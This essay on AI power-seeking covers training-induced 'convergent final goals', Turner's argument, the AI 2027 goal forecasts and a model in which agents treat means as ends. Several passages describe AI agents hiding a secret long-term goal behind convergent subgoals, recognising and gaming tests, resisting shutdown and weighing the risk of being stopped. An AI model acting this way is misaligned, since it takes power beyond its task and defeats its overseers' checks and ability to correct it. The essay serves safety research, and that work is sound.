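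People also disagree about how many ends would lead a capable planner to seek power. In the comments on a later post by Ngo, *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one commenter claimed that even a modest goal, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, had turned out to be dangerous when people worked through the details. Ngo replied that he could pursue that goal himself without causing a catastrophe. The commenter then asked him to imagine waking up in the body of a giant robot, on a planet whose inhabitants are easy to overpower and want him to move a berry. The commenter argued that Ngo would surely take over their computers and rescue his friends on Earth.

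He probably would, but he would do it because he cares about his friends, not because moving a berry requires power over aliens. So the example does little to show that modest goals are dangerous. It better illustrates what can happen when an agent has ends besides the one its users gave it.

### How training might make power an end

Ngo wrote the later post partly because Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns the goals an agent could have, whereas the important question is which goals training is likely to produce. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the power theorems. Ngo predicts that training agents on difficult enough tasks in rich enough environments will turn self-preservation, resources, knowledge and power from widely useful means into ends, which he calls "convergent final goals".

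On his account, the agent does not have to work out that power is useful. Training adjusts an agent's weights in whatever direction improves its score, so it will tend to instil these ends if agents score better with them than without. Ngo suspects that people came to have similar ends for many of the same reasons. Singh and colleagues' search over reward functions likewise selected a penalty for thirst because learners with that penalty ate more.

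Like the breadth hypothesis, this prediction is most plausible for agents that plan badly, because an agent that always saw when power would help would gain nothing by also wanting power for its own sake.

Ngo acknowledges that training environments differ from the real world, so they may reward different things. If an agent can't improve itself in training, for example, it won't acquire self-improvement as an end, although it may later realise that it would be a useful means. Ngo still expects that environments rich enough to produce general intelligence would require agents to act over long periods, and would therefore reward some seeking of influence.

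Training also changes an agent in small steps, so it can instil only what those steps lead to. An agent is very unlikely to stumble on a way to tamper with its own reward during training, so training is unlikely to instil that desire directly. For a similar reason, Ngo leaves open whether agents will come to want a high score for its own sake. He also sets aside cases where other AI systems judge an agent's work in ways that no group of people could.

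Alex Turner's argument in *Intrinsic power seeking* starts from the tasks people will want done. It has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. Doing this will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI system will complete these tasks by seeking power.
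5. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce the actions by which it sought power.
6. There is a decent chance that the parts of the network that training reinforced will put gaining power for the AI's own sake first, and not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that there is a decent chance the AI system will seek power for itself when it can.

Premises 1 and 2 describe what developers already do. Premise 3 is true if "power" includes any file permission, tool or piece of information that lets an agent do more. But if "power" means money or control over people, few of today's training tasks involve it. The conclusion is alarming only if the AI system wants this second kind of power, so the argument depends on a liking for small kinds of access growing into a desire for money or control over people.

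In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests this could happen when an agent learns to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. An agent that likes having permissions, saved notes and extra tools might come to regard all of them as forms of power, as some savers come to think of everything money buys as freedom. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for AI systems to acquire goals far-reaching enough to give them a reason to take over. In a comment on the post, he said he mainly expected agents to systematize convergent final goals, and gave curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources as examples of what training probably rewards.

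The same preferences could also be special cases of wanting to do a job well, which is another broad value and seems at least as simple. Nobody knows how to predict which of the two values an agent would end up with.

Premise 6 combines two claims, that the AI system wants power as an end and that it wants the power for itself. An assistant that kept piling up money in its user's account long after the user had asked it to stop would be treating money as an end without taking any for itself. An assistant that skimmed money to pay for a secret project would be taking it for itself as a means. Turner's conclusion requires both claims, but the mechanisms described earlier support only the first.

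Turner's argument also doesn't depend on the breadth hypothesis. "Many tasks" could mean many kinds of task or simply a large number of them. If power becomes an end because seeking it has often led to reward, the variety of tasks doesn't matter. So evidence against the breadth hypothesis would weaken the argument only if the number of rewards also turned out not to matter.

### How likely do forecasters think it is?

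*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might surpass people. In the ending its authors thought more likely, AI systems with the wrong goals kill nearly everyone in 2030. Writing the scenario therefore meant deciding what goals those systems would have. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sets out the possibilities considered for Agent-3, a fictional system that does the work of a research engineer faster and more cheaply than a person.

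One of their categories covers "proxies", things that went with reward in training but may not elsewhere, including widely useful means that become ends. Kokotajlo's example of a proxy is a score. An agent trained on thousands of computer games might come to want numbers to go up, and a score counter in its office chat program would then distract it from its work. His examples of widely useful means include learning, gathering resources and getting out of repetitive situations, which are often traps. An agent that wanted to escape repetition for its own sake would have something like boredom.

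Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely it was that a kind of goal would feature prominently in what Agent-3 does:

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals that the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The goals that the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
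| Proxies or widely useful means | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to at least 250% because an AI system could have several kinds of goal at once. On average, each forecaster expected about two and a half of the six kinds. The estimates of 50%, 80% and 50% also cover goals such as a liking for score counters, so they are not estimates of how likely Agent-3 is to want power.

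In August 2026, on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave a lower figure for a more specific scenario, in which an AI system with several competing drives reflects on how to reconcile them, as a person might when thinking about philosophy, and adopts widely useful means as its top goal. He recalled that the team had given this "maybe 10% or 20%", though he said he had forgotten the exact number. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a goal can feature prominently without being the top one, and because proxies are a much larger category.

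None of these numbers comes from a model or a count of past cases. Lifland said the team listed hypotheses, argued about them and put the one they thought most likely into the story. They also began with the view that the AI system's goals would be wrong, and he called predicting such things one of the hardest parts of the project. The forecasts are useful mainly as evidence that people who had long thought about the question took the possibility seriously and still disagreed. For example, their estimates of the chance that reward would be a prominent goal included both 5% and 50%.

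### Why power and not obedience?

Kokotajlo himself raises the main objection, which is that the intended goals also correlate with reward in training, so an agent might learn those instead. The breadth hypothesis seems to strengthen this objection, because doing what the user asked earns reward on nearly every task, whereas getting more access helps on only some. If being useful in many situations turns a means into an end, an agent should come to value obedience at least as much as power.

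His reply relies on an experiment much like the one in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. A small network trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner, and when the cheese was somewhere else, the network went past it to that corner. Both goals had earned the same reward in training, so reward can't explain why the network learned one and not the other. Kokotajlo explains the result by saying that some goals are simpler or easier for a network to learn, but he admits that predicting which ones is still closer to an art than a science.

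"Do what the instructions say" is probably easier for a language model to learn than "get the cheese" is for a maze network, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text in which people follow instructions. This is a good reason to expect obedience to be one of a language-model agent's ends, but not a reason to expect it to be the only one. An agent that mostly aims to do as it is told may also value access somewhat for its own sake.

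Kokotajlo also objects that widely useful means are a rather specific group. An agent could come to value any of countless proxies, so it isn't obvious why it would value curiosity or resources instead of score counters. The natural reply is that a score counter is correlated with reward only in games, while information is correlated with reward almost everywhere. But this reply assumes the breadth hypothesis, which even the small model of breadth doesn't fully support.

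Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 games with a score counter that always goes with reward, and it never sees a counter anywhere else. The formula n / (1 + n + m) gives the counter a weight of 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If information is useful in 900 of another 1,000 tasks and useless in the other 100, its weight is 900/1,001, or about 0.90. The counter is the narrower proxy, but it gets the higher weight because the agent has never found it useless.

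Breadth still matters after training, though for a different reason. Few offices have a score counter, so an agent's liking for counters would seldom affect what it did. Information, access and resources are available nearly everywhere, so even a weaker liking for them could influence a large share of its decisions.

### How much harm could a slight liking do?

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy construct a case in which an agent's slight liking for some means is disastrous, even though its main end is the one its developers intended.

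The agent moves between three states. An ordinary state is worth 0 per step, a means is worth −1, and an end is worth a large amount, M. The agent can reach the end only through the means. After reaching the end, it always returns to the ordinary state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. The only decision that matters much is whether to move on from the means or stay there.

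If M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 in the ordinary state, one at the means and one at the end. An agent that keeps making the trip earns an average of (1,000 − 1) / 102, or about 9.8, per step, which is the highest average possible.

Now suppose the reward function wrongly gives 50 for the means, a twentieth of the reward for the end. Under it, a round trip earns (1,000 + 50) / 102, or about 10.3 per step, while staying at the means earns 50 per step. The agent therefore goes to the means and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any mistaken reward for the means above 9.9, or about 1% of the reward for the end, has the same effect.

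The result depends on how rarely the agent can reach the end. If ε were 0.1, a round trip would take only 12 steps and earn 87.5 per step under the same mistaken reward function. This is more than the agent would earn by staying at the means, so it would move on, as its designers wanted. If the mistaken reward for the means is a twentieth of the reward for the end, the agent stays at the means only when ε is below 1/19.

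Marklund and colleagues are especially interested in reward functions that mix up a state's reward with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. In the example with ε = 0.01, the means has a value about 979 higher than the ordinary state's, because the end comes next. A reward function made of 98% true reward and 2% value would give the means 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 979, or about 18.6, which is well above what it takes to trap the agent. They prove that even the slightest mixture leads to the worst outcome if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

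This mistake is easy to make when a system infers a reward function from people's choices, as with Alice and her vegetables. Developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They assume that people judge only what happens in the clips, but people also consider where the behaviour is leading. Marklund and colleagues show that if the clips are one step long and people take this into account, the method can learn a state's value and treat all of it as reward.

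They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function of this kind. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but the reward function favoured the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed up and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer. A system that learned from their transcripts might value each short success, and a cured patient would provide no more of them. It could therefore keep asking for one minute and never help the patient improve. In another example, people want a system to shut down, and its reward function gives some credit for steps towards shutting down. The system then has a reason to stay on to keep taking those steps.

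In all of these cases the error is in the reward function, and the agent pursues exactly what it rewards. Turner and Ngo worry instead that developers reward only finished tasks and the agent comes to want the means anyway. The three-state example is not evidence that this happens, but it can show how bad the consequences might be if it did, because the same arithmetic applies to an agent whose own ends give the means a value of 50.

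With a faulty reward function, more training makes the agent surer that it should stay at the means. If only the liking is faulty, an agent that stays there in training loses 1 at every step, so training pushes it to leave. A mistaken liking is therefore most likely to survive if it doesn't reduce the agent's reward in training, for example because the agent never had the chance to keep the kind of power that people later give it.

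Power fits the example rather well in other respects, because an agent can usually book a particular venue only once but can keep access to the payment system indefinitely. The agent in the example gets trapped because it compares long-run totals. An agent that cared only about the next few steps would often move on from the means to the end, which is worth 1,000 and is one step away. So a slight liking for power may be most dangerous in the far-sighted planners that the usual argument is about.

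### Does it matter which kind of agent we have?

Gwern's doubts about the distinction were partly a response to two predictions by Turner, which he quotes in the discussion of *Intrinsic power seeking*. Turner predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations, in ways that didn't seem to belong to any larger plan. Gwern answered that both already seemed true, and that he would expect them of any flexible agent that has to handle whatever billions of people might ask of it. He saw no reason to care if such an agent takes precautions because some part of it wants power for its own sake.

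A reader passed this on to Turner and reported his reply. Turner said he meant that the agent as a whole would want power, not that small parts of the network have desires of their own. He also meant that the parts which made the agent seek power would not be serving a larger plan. Gwern said he didn't understand this answer, and the exchange ended there.

Gwern is right that Turner's two predictions can't settle the matter, because a sensible planner would often do the same things. But the two kinds of agent respond differently to the same safeguards. In the booking example, an agent that cares only about the venue will leave the payment system alone if the chance of being stopped is above about 1%, while an agent that also values the access at 0.05 will take the risk until that chance reaches about 6%. Developers who designed their safeguards for the first agent would have too weak a deterrent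 against the second.

The clearest way to tell the agents apart is to offer power that can't help with anything. Unfortunately, an agent with a secret long-term goal complicates this. As *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* points out, agents with very different ultimate ends pursue many of the same widely useful means, so an agent could go most of the way towards an ambitious goal while behaving almost exactly like a harmless one. A test should therefore distinguish three kinds of agent:

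| What the experimenter does | Wants power only for its current task | Wants power for a secret long-term goal | Wants power as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers lasting access after the task is finished | Declines it | Takes it, if it expects to get away with it | Takes it |
| Offers access that does nothing and expires in ten minutes | Declines it | Declines it | May take it |
| Sets a task that would go better if the agent handed control to someone else | Hands over control | Hands over control if refusing would look suspicious | Hesitates, and may do the task worse |
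| Makes it likelier that somebody will stop the agent | Stops seeking power once the risk outweighs the help with its task | Waits for a safer opportunity | Keeps seeking power for longer than its task justifies |

The offer of expiring access is the most informative, because neither of the agents that want power as a means has a reason to take it. The experimenter should run the usual checks for ignorance and habit, and should also offer something equally useless that gives no power, such as a decorative badge, to see whether the agent accepts everything.

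She would learn much less from a refusal. Someone who loves power may have no interest in being mayor for ten minutes, and an agent might likewise want only power that lasts. A capable agent might also recognise the test and decline to keep its chances of getting something better. It would then behave like the agent with a secret goal, whatever its reason for wanting power.

The remedies also differ. If agents have come to want access as an end because it was nearly always useful in training, developers can add tasks where access is available but useless, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with surplus keys. Those tasks would do little about an agent with a secret long-term goal, because it could ignore useless access throughout training and still want useful access afterwards.
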